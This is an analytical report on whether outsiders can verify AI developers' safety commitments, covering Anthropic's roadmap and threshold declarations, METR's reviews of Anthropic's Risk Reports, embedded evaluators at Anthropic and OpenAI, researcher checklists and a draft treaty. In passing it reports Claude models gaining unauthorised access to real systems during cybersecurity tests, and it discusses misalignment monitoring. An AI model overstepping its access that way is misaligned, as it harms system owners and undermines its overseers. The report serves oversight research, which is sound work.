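The results since February don't settle the question. Anthropic was "highly confident" of meeting both of its April deadlines, so it might well have done that work on time without announcing it. The red-teaming goal is better evidence, since Anthropic was less sure of success and still finished early. For data retention, Anthropic decided that a public date wouldn't help, because "other internal processes" would keep the work moving. That may be true, but the same could be true of any other goal on the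 roadmap. Anthropic could test the argument properly by comparing how often it meets public deadlines with how often it meets internal ones it considered equally difficult.

The main objection is that Anthropic sets, edits and grades its own goals. It could choose things it was going to do anyway, move inconvenient dates and grade itself generously. Mowshowitz complained that the goals are "fully subject to change" and that the whole policy requires readers to trust Anthropic. He did count maintaining the roadmap among the policy's more important promises, and thought it had some good details.

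In Anthropic's favour, it volunteered that it had neglected the physical security controls and done less red-teaming of its alignment arguments than it had intended, which outsiders probably wouldn't have found out otherwise. Employees can read the unredacted goals, so some would notice a plainly false grade. But outsiders can't tell how many shortfalls Anthropic has left out, and an employee in one department may not know what another has achieved.

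A public deadline could motivate Anthropic's staff even if the company grades itself, so the objection doesn't refute the forcing-function argument. But a public deadline motivates more than an internal one mainly because missing it is embarrassing, and Anthropic has little reason to fear embarrassment over a failure outsiders can't see. The deadline for the evaluator proposal should therefore put more pressure on the company than the deadline for "moving toward" better monitoring, even though better monitoring would probably do more for safety.

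### The five questions

The table applies the five questions to one completed goal and two open ones.

| | Beat the bug bounty | Improve security across the board | Publish a proposal on evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What do they do? | Find more substantial jailbreaks than all bounty participants together | Achieve a "strong majority" of a list of improvements | Publish a proposal covering funding, access and independence |
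| By when? | 1 January 2027, declared complete on 6 October 2026 | 1 July 2027 | 15 December 2026 |
| What could an outsider see? | Summary figures, without the jailbreaks or the scoring | Anthropic's own account of its progress | The proposal, or its absence |
| What follows from failure? | An update to the roadmap | An update to the roadmap | The same, except that outsiders could see the failure for themselves |

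All three goals have a named actor and a date, but outsiders can clearly check only the evaluator proposal. To check the other two, someone would need to see the jailbreaks, the scoring and the full list of security improvements. METR's staff might be able to, because they have had employee-like access to Anthropic since October, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

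## What outside evaluators could confirm at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Outsiders have tested one of Anthropic's thresholds against the company's own data. The threshold is for automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much this automation was speeding up Anthropic's progress, and estimated that the pace had roughly doubled. Anthropic had defined the threshold largely as a doubling, and declared that it had met the threshold five days after METR published.

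### Three definitions in five months

In version 3.0 of the RSP, from February 2026, AI would meet the threshold by compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic has since dropped those baseline years. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, there are two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four conditions:

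- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI;
- this is also twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models;
- the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automation, and not to more staff or computing power;
- the trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

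Doubling the rate of progress is harder than it sounds because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a year, for a ninefold combined gain (3 × 3). Making two years of progress in one would require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of ordinary improvement in one. Anthropic warns that doubling its researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily be enough to double the rate of progress.

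The second condition is new. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) compared progress only with what Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that progress would have slowed to 60% of its old best pace without AI but is running at 120% with it. AI has doubled the pace, which would have been enough under the April version but isn't now, because the pace is only 1.2 times the old best.

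Anthropic made the change because it wants the threshold to capture the start of a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If other factors slow progress as much as AI speeds it up, there may be no such loop. This reasoning makes sense, but the change also made the threshold harder to meet while Anthropic's models were getting close to it. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", but it kept a number in it, whereas Google removed the number from its own AI R&D threshold.

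### What meeting the threshold requires

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause. The company says it will carry out the kinds of security, monitoring and alignment work covered by its dated goals, and publish Risk Reports on the results. It only recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing its models.

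A model that crosses the threshold also counts as "highly capable", which can trigger Anthropic's promises to delay and its promise of external review.

### What METR found

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

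METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Measure | Pace compared with the earlier period |
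|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

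METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it was very unsure. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

These estimates don't show that Anthropic had met its threshold. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. For AI to have doubled the pace, it would have had to reach about 2.7, compared with about 1.3 without AI. This calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing in the earlier period. If it was already helping then, its effect is larger.

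Readers can't examine most of the evidence METR relied on. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the redactions removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace could help its rivals do the same. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not have settled the matter.

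### "Less than a factor of 2"

METR also checked the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, in which Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its progress, but by less than a factor of 2. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

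METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought the public version understated this, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then, a week after the stricter definition took effect. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

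In an earlier, harsher review in May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its rating of the risk from automated R&D as "very low". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought its sample size and question framing made the results weak evidence about risk.

### Met on expected progress

Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording changed. In the original filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace of progress and its expectations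 for future models, not on evidence from current ones.

METR's report came out between the two amendments and may have influenced the decision, but even before the report was published, Anthropic expected to meet the threshold. The day before the announcement, Anthropic wrote in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading.

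Because the threshold was numerical, METR could compare 1.97 with 2 and object to how Anthropic had described the result. But Anthropic still had to choose a measure of progress, estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, and decide how much of the difference automation explained. It also relied on a forecast of future progress, but hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't assess the basis for the decision.

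It makes sense to let expectations count because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waits for proof may act too late. Anthropic also used its discretion cautiously here, since it could have waited for clearer evidence from current models. But declaring that the threshold had been met placed fairly little burden on the company, because it didn't have to stop anything as a result. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

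The declaration may not have made any model "highly capable". Anthropic applies that term to a model it concludes has crossed the threshold, and it had just said Mythos 5.2 hadn't. On a strict reading, Anthropic has met the threshold without having a model that crosses it. Its promises to delay may still apply, because they also cover models it "will imminently develop", but the rule on external review covers only models in a Risk Report.

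### The misalignment review

METR had less information when it reviewed another part of the August report, on whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither. METR made small changes after getting Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

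The outside evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would suppose.

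METR and Anthropic agreed on the level of risk but only partly on the reasons. Anthropic argued in its report that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. METR relied mostly on the first kind of argument, which gets weaker as models improve. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, that argument may soon stop being reassuring.

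### Terms of access

The RSP requires an external review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", meaning readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. The Trust can also request a review at any time, but that review can be private.

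When a review is required, Anthropic must send the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust. It can withhold only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. It asks for public comments within 30 days, including on whether its redactions were justified. Reviewers can't disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like.

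In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees', comparing them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they inspect. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. Amodei calls embedded evaluation a voluntary and unilateral commitment, and version 3.4 of the RSP doesn't require it.

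OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Since GPT-4, OpenAI had supported outside testing of its models before release, covering dangers such as deception and hacking. Evaluators working inside the company may also be able to check its conduct, such as how fast its staff can stop a model.

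| | Review required by the RSP | METR's October review | METR staff inside Anthropic | Assessors inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All of a Risk Report | The misalignment section | Employee-like access for six people | Agreed separately with each |
| Redaction | Reviewers must protect confidential information | Anthropic could redact anything | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
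| Veto or delay | No veto, and comments requested within 30 days | Anthropic could veto | No veto | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Funding | Reviewers can have no financial interest in Anthropic | METR takes no payment | METR takes no payment | METR takes no payment |

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. Refusing payment is METR's own policy, so it doesn't show how the other three assessors are funded.

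METR can't do this work without access from the companies, which could compromise its independence. Anthropic tries to address this in its RSP by excluding reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them, but that is an easy condition to meet. METR's record is better evidence of its independence. It criticised Anthropic's February report in May, still got deeper access in August, and then criticised Anthropic again.

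### Who can check what

Anyone could confirm that METR published its reviews, but only METR and Anthropic's staff could check whether "less than a factor of 2" was a fair description of the private data. METR's work counts as external verification because METR saw enough evidence to disagree, and did. Other people still can't check the conclusion themselves and have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has no product to sell.

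METR states whether its findings depend on evidence that it can't publish, so readers know where they are relying on its judgement. A second evaluator with the same evidence would help more, because readers could see whether the two agreed. OpenAI's four assessors could check one another's findings in this way, but only if their scopes overlap.

Outside evaluators can also improve a company's own checks. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else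 as serious.

The next test may be a six-week delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November. It is holding back its latest frontier model to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Amodei said it could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anyone will be able to see if Anthropic releases the model early. Outside evaluators could judge whether the safeguards had improved enough only if they could examine them and Anthropic had said what "satisfied" means.

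### The five questions

| | External review of Risk Reports | METR staff inside Anthropic | Assessors inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Anthropic, with reviewers the Trust approves | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and four named organisations |
| What do they do? | Anthropic shares the report and asks for a public review | Anthropic gives employee-like access and lets METR publish | OpenAI gives access within an agreed scope and lets the assessors publish |
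| By when? | When a report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted | From October 2026 | From November 2026 |
| What could an outsider see? | The review, or its absence | METR's reports, with any redactions | The assessors' reports, with any redactions and possibly late |
| What follows from failure? | Internal "corrective action", with no outside penalty stated | Possible public criticism from METR | Possible public criticism from the assessors |

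Anthropic's promise of external review is checkable once it applies, but the company has a lot of control over whether it does. Its next Risk Report is due by the end of February 2027. If that report is heavily redacted and no public review follows, Anthropic may have decided that none of the report's models is highly capable, even though it has declared the threshold met.

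## Checklists that researchers have written for AI developers

METR could check Anthropic's claim about its pace of research because Anthropic had put a number in its own policy. Outsiders can also set standards themselves, and since 2024 several researchers have written checklists of recommendations for developers. No company has signed these recommendations, so a company that ignores one isn't breaking a promise. But if a recommendation is precise enough, anyone can use it to assess a company.

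### The lists and their authors

Zach Stein-Perlman wrote *What AI companies should do* (2024) for companies he considers responsible, and thinks they should follow it even if their competitors don't. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn asked what a company should do if it expected to build AGI by 2027 and wouldn't accept a delay of more than three months. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, one of the evaluators OpenAI has since given internal access, but he was giving his own opinion.

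Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) is a plan for an imaginary developer called Magma, whose only aim is to prevent AI, or people using it, from overthrowing democratic governments. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), a workshop paper that Clymer wrote with Duan and colleagues, proposes a few safeguards for when AI does much of a developer's research.

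The fifth list, Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024), sets out what Anthropic or a similar developer would need to achieve. Bowman led a safety research group at Anthropic and drew on internal discussions with the company's permission. But he wrote that nothing in the piece was "a firm commitment on behalf of Anthropic", and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points.

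All five are about what developers should do. Other plans are addressed to governments, such as the 23 recommendations that the think tank IFP published in August 2026.

### A security item with a price

Stein-Perlman's most precise item is about protecting model weights and code. He thinks that once AI can massively accelerate AI research, developers will need "extreme security", enough to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Otherwise a thief could use the stolen model to build better ones, and the developer couldn't slow down for safety without losing its lead.

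Extreme security is expensive and not yet necessary, so he doesn't ask companies to operate under it now. He asks them to be able to switch it on:

- the company should have this ability before 2027;
- switching it on should take about three months;
- it should cost at most about $10 billion to implement and $10 billion a year to run, and slow research by no more than 75%.

A company that could protect its weights only by nearly stopping research wouldn't qualify. Even so, the limit is generous. It allows research to slow to a quarter of its normal speed, so that two years of work yields six months' worth of progress, and it allows security to cost $30 billion over that time. A company whose trials showed a 60% slowdown would pass this part of the test, but an 85% slowdown would fail.

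The item does fairly well on the five questions. It applies to any company building very powerful AI, so a reader can name the companies it covers. The action is harder to confirm, because having no known thefts proves little. A state might not have tried yet, or might have succeeded without anyone noticing. A drill would be better evidence. A company could isolate part of its research for a few months and measure how long the switch took and how much the work slowed down.

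Stein-Perlman wants the company to publish a roadmap and publicly explain its security goals. He also suggests publishing supporting evidence, such as a summary from penetration testers (specialists who try to break in), with sensitive details removed. He does not specify a consequence for failure.

The date is conditional. Stein-Perlman wrote that AI able to massively accelerate research could plausibly appear as early as 2027, and that if so, companies should plan to be ready before then. He also introduced the figures for time and cost with "e.g.", as Google did with its 2x threshold, and didn't explain where they came from. Still, a company that thought $10 billion was too much could name its own figure.

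### Where developers stand on it

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, no developer appears to have said that it could switch on this kind of security within three months. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an article that lists security measures for AI companies, puts the leading developers at about level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. A level 3 system can probably stop criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state agencies, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority ones. Stein-Perlman considers even level 5 a stopgap.

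Companies already rely on security, but against weaker thieves. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all now say their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. Part of their case for safety is that extremists can't steal the weights. Keeping out extremists is much easier than keeping out a state, but even a less demanding standard can be hard to meet. In April 2026, a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access.

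Anthropic has published the most relevant work. Its small mock-up of research under extreme security was partly meant to measure the effect on productivity, which Stein-Perlman capped at 75%. By October, Anthropic had also looked at the systems that would take longest to change and begun putting some of the necessary controls into production. It didn't publish the effect on productivity or say how long a full switch would take. Readers could compare those two figures with Stein-Perlman's if Anthropic published them.

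Stein-Perlman advised companies to start with building and retrofitting data centres, because AI will soon be able to speed up software work but not construction. Anthropic has made less visible progress on this part than on any other. It left the physical controls out of its mock-up and added data-centre security to its goals only in October.

### Twelve more items

None of the lists states a consequence for failure, and all are addressed to developers, so the table covers the other three questions.

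| List | Item | By when? | What could an outsider see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein-Perlman | Show risk assessments and deployment plans to auditors, who publish a summary and an overall estimate of the risk | When AI can triple the rate of R&D | The summary |
| Stein-Perlman | State a plausible worst-case outcome from AI and how likely it is | No date | The statement |
| Hobbhahn | Reach security level 4 or higher | When AI can replace a top researcher | Little, unless outside testers report |
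| Hobbhahn | Give the company's own security team each new model about three months early | Before each release | Nothing, unless the company publishes the date |
| Hobbhahn | Accept up to twice the cost, or five times for high-stakes uses, to keep a model's reasoning readable | No date | Cost figures, if the company publishes them |
| Clymer | Spend most safety resources on preparing for future risks | Until AI speeds up AI software research more than threefold | Accounts, if the company publishes them |
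| Clymer | Agree with other developers on what would trigger a slowdown | In advance | The agreement, if it is public |
| Clymer and colleagues | Quickly tell the home government about catastrophic risks that arise from automated research | When such a risk emerges | Nothing, unless the government says so |
| Clymer and colleagues | Stop insiders and outsiders from stealing critical AI software | When AI could rapidly improve itself to a catastrophic level | Little, unless outside testers report |
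| Bowman | Defend weights against all but the most sophisticated state attacks | Early transformative AI | Whatever the company demonstrates to third parties |
| Bowman | Defend weights against top-priority attacks by the most advanced states | Before AI becomes broadly superhuman | The same |
| Bowman | Defer to outside organisations on whether a safety argument is good enough | As competent organisations appear | The commitment, and the organisations' rulings |

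Hobbhahn wants a company's security team to get a new model three months before anyone outside does, so that the team can use it to find and fix weaknesses in the company's own systems. This would be the easiest of these proposals to make checkable, because the release date is already public and the company would only have to add the date on which its security team got the model. Hobbhahn guessed that early access wasn't normal practice, mainly because of inertia and office politics.

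Hobbhahn's spending item has precise figures but would be much harder to check. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and he wants developers to keep that text understandable and honest even if a different design would be cheaper. Suppose readable reasoning made a model three times as expensive to run. By his figures, a company should pay this for high-stakes work but needn't for ordinary use. But the company would have to build a comparable model without readable reasoning to measure the difference in expense, and decide which work counted as high-stakes.

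Clymer's spending item has a similar problem. "Most" means more than half, but a company could describe the same research as a response to current risks or as preparation for future ones.

### Why most items wait for a capability

Ten of the twelve items in the table have a trigger or timing, but none has a calendar date. Stein-Perlman explains the appeal of triggers. A company that decides in advance how to respond to a warning sign doesn't have to guess which risks will turn up. People who worry about AI expect the warning signs to appear and the company to act, while people who don't worry expect that it will never have to. The two groups would have to agree on a forecast to set a date.

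A trigger also takes effect sooner or later depending on how fast the technology advances. Hobbhahn thought AI might replace top researchers in 2027 but could do so by the end of 2025. If he had asked for level 4 security by January 2027, the deadline would have come too late in the faster case. If progress had been much slower, companies would have paid for the security years before they needed it.

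As with OpenAI's thresholds, the safeguards may not be ready in time. Stein-Perlman considered asking companies to promise not to create a very dangerous model until they could protect its weights. He worried that this security would take so long to build that a company would have to either continue unsafely or pause while less scrupulous rivals got ahead.

Suppose, for illustration, that the security takes 24 months to build. A company that starts work when its AI reaches the trigger is exposed for 24 months. If it starts 24 months before it expects to reach the trigger, but progress is six months faster than forecast, it is exposed for six months. If it has prepared early enough to switch the security on within three months, it is exposed for three months at most. Stein-Perlman's item therefore sets a date for preparing the security and leaves the decision to switch it on until the danger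 is closer. Few of the other items separate preparing the security from switching it on.

It can also be hard to tell when a company has reached a trigger. Bowman divides his list into three stages, and the second begins when AI could replace people in any job they can do remotely. He expects this stage to arrive "gradually and somewhat ambiguously", so nobody will be sure when the tasks from the first stage are overdue.

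Thresholds with numbers are still ambiguous if the numbers measure different things. The deadline for Stein-Perlman's auditing item is when AI can triple "the rate of R&D". Clymer's Magma should scale up its AI at nearly full speed until AI makes AI *software* research more than three times as fast as it was with 2024 systems. Clymer thinks this might speed up overall progress by only about 1.5 times, and he calls the number three "fairly arbitrary".

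These measures now give different results at Anthropic. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. METR estimated that the company's overall pace had roughly doubled. The auditing item is therefore already due if "the rate of R&D" means staff productivity, but not if it means overall progress. By Clymer's rough conversion, a doubling of the overall pace would take Anthropic past his threefold trigger. The comparison is loose, because METR used a different baseline and didn't attribute the whole doubling to AI. But a developer following Clymer's plan might already have reached the point where he stops recommending full speed.

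Precise items are at least easier to dispute. Bowman's list and a comment on it by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, each named a security level and the point at which developers would need it, so readers can see exactly where the two disagree. Bowman would let developers reach early transformative AI with defences that the most sophisticated states could still beat. Greenblatt objected that the list required stronger security a stage too late. He argued that developers need at least security level 5 as soon as AI makes the people working on AI software more than five times as productive.

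### Items that nobody could fail

Stein-Perlman warns that his post is incomplete and that some of its actions have the form "do good things in area X or avoid risk Y". For example, he says companies should "do great risk assessment" and not "get in the way of good policy". Thomson and colleagues would not have counted either as an election pledge. Hobbhahn doesn't think his suggestions are "anywhere near sufficient" and says that each section could be a 50-page report. He also wants companies to have a safety culture that perhaps only militaries have today, but thinks this is probably impossible in the time available.

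Clymer is least specific about the period he thinks most dangerous, after AI has greatly accelerated research. He says Magma should then join a coordinated pause if one is plausible. If no pause is plausible and Magma is keeping up with the leaders, it should automate its research. If it is falling behind, it should slow down alone and spend far more on safety. Clymer holds the last two rules only weakly, and he leaves Magma to judge whether a pause is plausible and whether it is keeping up.

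Bowman offers a good test for such wording, the LeCun Test, named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for doubting that AI threatens humanity. A policy passes if another developer that adopted it, with someone in charge who thinks the safety concerns are mostly nonsense, would still behave safely or would at least fail "in a very visible and accountable way". An instruction to do great risk assessment fails because a sceptic could write two pages and call them great. An instruction to publish the date on which the security team got each model passes because everyone would notice if a sceptic ignored it.

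Bowman's own list has a large gap. He wrote that developers must have "fully, perfectly solved" alignment, or something almost as hard, before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Greenblatt complained that Bowman named no concrete research bets that might achieve this. That criticism is fair, although Bowman did name several bets for the earlier stage, including interpretability and ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they can't easily judge.

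Greenblatt preferred to build AI that is just trustworthy enough for people to hand the problem over to it. When another commenter asked how developers would make it trustworthy, he answered that the main plan was to have AI do huge amounts of research, and admitted that "we don't have amazing proposals here". Neither of them could have written a precise item, because nobody knew how to solve the problem. Stein-Perlman had less reason to be vague when he wrote "great risk assessment", since he could have said which risks a company should assess and how often.

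### Lists from 2026

The more recent lists are narrower and more detailed. Charnock and colleagues cover only what developers should disclose about the models they use internally for important work, such as AI research or generating training data. They ask how long these models usually run without human direction (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They suggest reporting benchmark scores every 90 days, or sooner after a major update to an internal model.

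Charnock and colleagues also ask what share of the company's internal computation went to these models, averaged over the month before publication. They let the company measure this in arithmetic operations, chip-hours or tokens, which makes the figure less precise than it looks. Suppose these models produce 20% of the tokens but need ten times as much computation per token as the rest. Their share of arithmetic operations is then 2 ÷ 2.8, or about 71%. Unless the item specified one unit, a company could choose whichever gave the more flattering figure, or change units between reports.

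The researchers weigh the drawbacks of each type of disclosure, which few of the earlier lists do. Rivals might move computing power to internal research if they learned that a company was doing so, so the researchers suggest giving such figures privately to regulators or auditors if a public summary would reveal too much. That protects the company but leaves the public with less to check. They also note that the benchmarks they name may soon be too easy for the best models, in which case a company could keep reporting its scores on time and tell readers almost nothing.

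*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends stronger security, roughly level 4 or higher, for internal models that are riskier than a company's best public one. To find them, the company would keep an inventory of all its internal models, including those without safety training and those that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave. It would also set its own timeline for improving security and report regularly on its progress. The timeline would make the promise checkable, but the company could choose a very slow one.

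### Signs of adoption

Developers have done several things that resemble items on the lists, but it is hard to show that any developer got the idea from a list. Anthropic's public roadmap and its mock-up of extreme security are much like Stein-Perlman's item. But Bowman had already written about isolating Anthropic's systems from outside networks, and Stein-Perlman cites Bowman's list, so the idea may have come from inside the company.

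METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic is close to Stein-Perlman's auditing item, except that he wanted auditors to see the company's plans for future deployments, and METR was reviewing a report on the risk as of July. The review is further from Bowman's version, in which the company would defer to the outside organisation, because Anthropic's external reviewers only give an opinion.

In February 2026, Anthropic listed an assessment of AI-assisted security tools, including automatic discovery and repair of weaknesses, among its candidates for ambitious security research. The idea overlaps with Hobbhahn's wish for companies to use their models to defend themselves. Anthropic chose two other projects. It may have done the assessment anyway, but it didn't publish a date for it.

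Other items describe what companies were already doing. Charnock and colleagues argue that the benchmark reports they propose would add little burden because developers already publish such scores when they release a model. A company that adopted this item would mostly be extending that practice to its internal models.

### Whether precision is free for outsiders

Stein-Perlman could easily write "$10B" because he doesn't have to raise the money, explain a 75% slowdown to investors or admit in January that he missed the deadline. Perhaps researchers put numbers in these lists only because they will never have to act on them.

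This point has some merit. Hobbhahn says he isn't an expert in security. He also concedes that a company unwilling to delay by more than three months might refuse to spend extra on readable reasoning, so his figures may be inconsistent. Stein-Perlman originally said that his items were worth doing unilaterally, but in another 2025 post he wrote that operating at level 5 would make a company less competitive if it acted alone, and that strong security therefore needs coordination. The two positions are compatible, because he had asked only for readiness, but the later one makes it less likely that a company would ever operate at that level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that proposals that ignore the cost of carrying them out "will lead to further inertia".

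Freedom from consequences isn't enough to make people precise, since most items on the lists are imprecise. Bowman wasn't binding anyone either, yet his list has no budget or deadlines, though he may have worried that readers would treat it as company policy. Developers can also be precise about rules they have to follow, as Anthropic was in 2023 when it wrote quite precise rules on matters such as when to test its models. It later loosened some of those rules, which suggests that precision is harder to keep up when it has consequences.

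Bowman warns that people trust a company's commitments less if they are too vague, but that a company that makes detailed commitments too early may misjudge what matters and bind itself to "needless costly busywork". Outsiders mostly avoid this second risk. If Stein-Perlman is wrong about the $10 billion, he can edit his post, but a company might already have spent the money.

The figures on these lists are poor evidence of what a company could achieve, and a company that misses them hasn't necessarily been negligent. The form of the items is more useful, because a company can keep it and change the numbers. For example, OpenAI, Google or Anthropic could each say how quickly it could switch on level 5 security, how much money that would cost, how much research it would have to give up, and when it expects to have that ability.

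Stein-Perlman has also made a less demanding suggestion, that companies say what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and admit when they fall short of it. Anthropic partly does this in its recommendations for the whole industry, which include roughly level 4 security. It could add to each Risk Report how far its own security is from that level.

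## Outside plans that specify how compliance would be verified

A single company could carry out most items on those checklists. Two other outside plans need governments to agree to limit AI development and to check on each other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called "AI 2040: Plan A" in July 2026. Both groups want AI progress to slow because they think companies racing to build AI far smarter than people could lose control of it. The United States and China would lead either deal, and both plans rely on verification because the two countries don't trust each other.

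### The limits in the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit how much computation a developer can use to train a model. This computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
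| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval in advance |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, to train an existing model further | Banned |

The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is fairly strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

Inspectors would have to know where the chips are to enforce the limits. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each government would have 120 days to find the clusters in its territory and register them with a new international technical body. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips.

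### One training run tested against the limits

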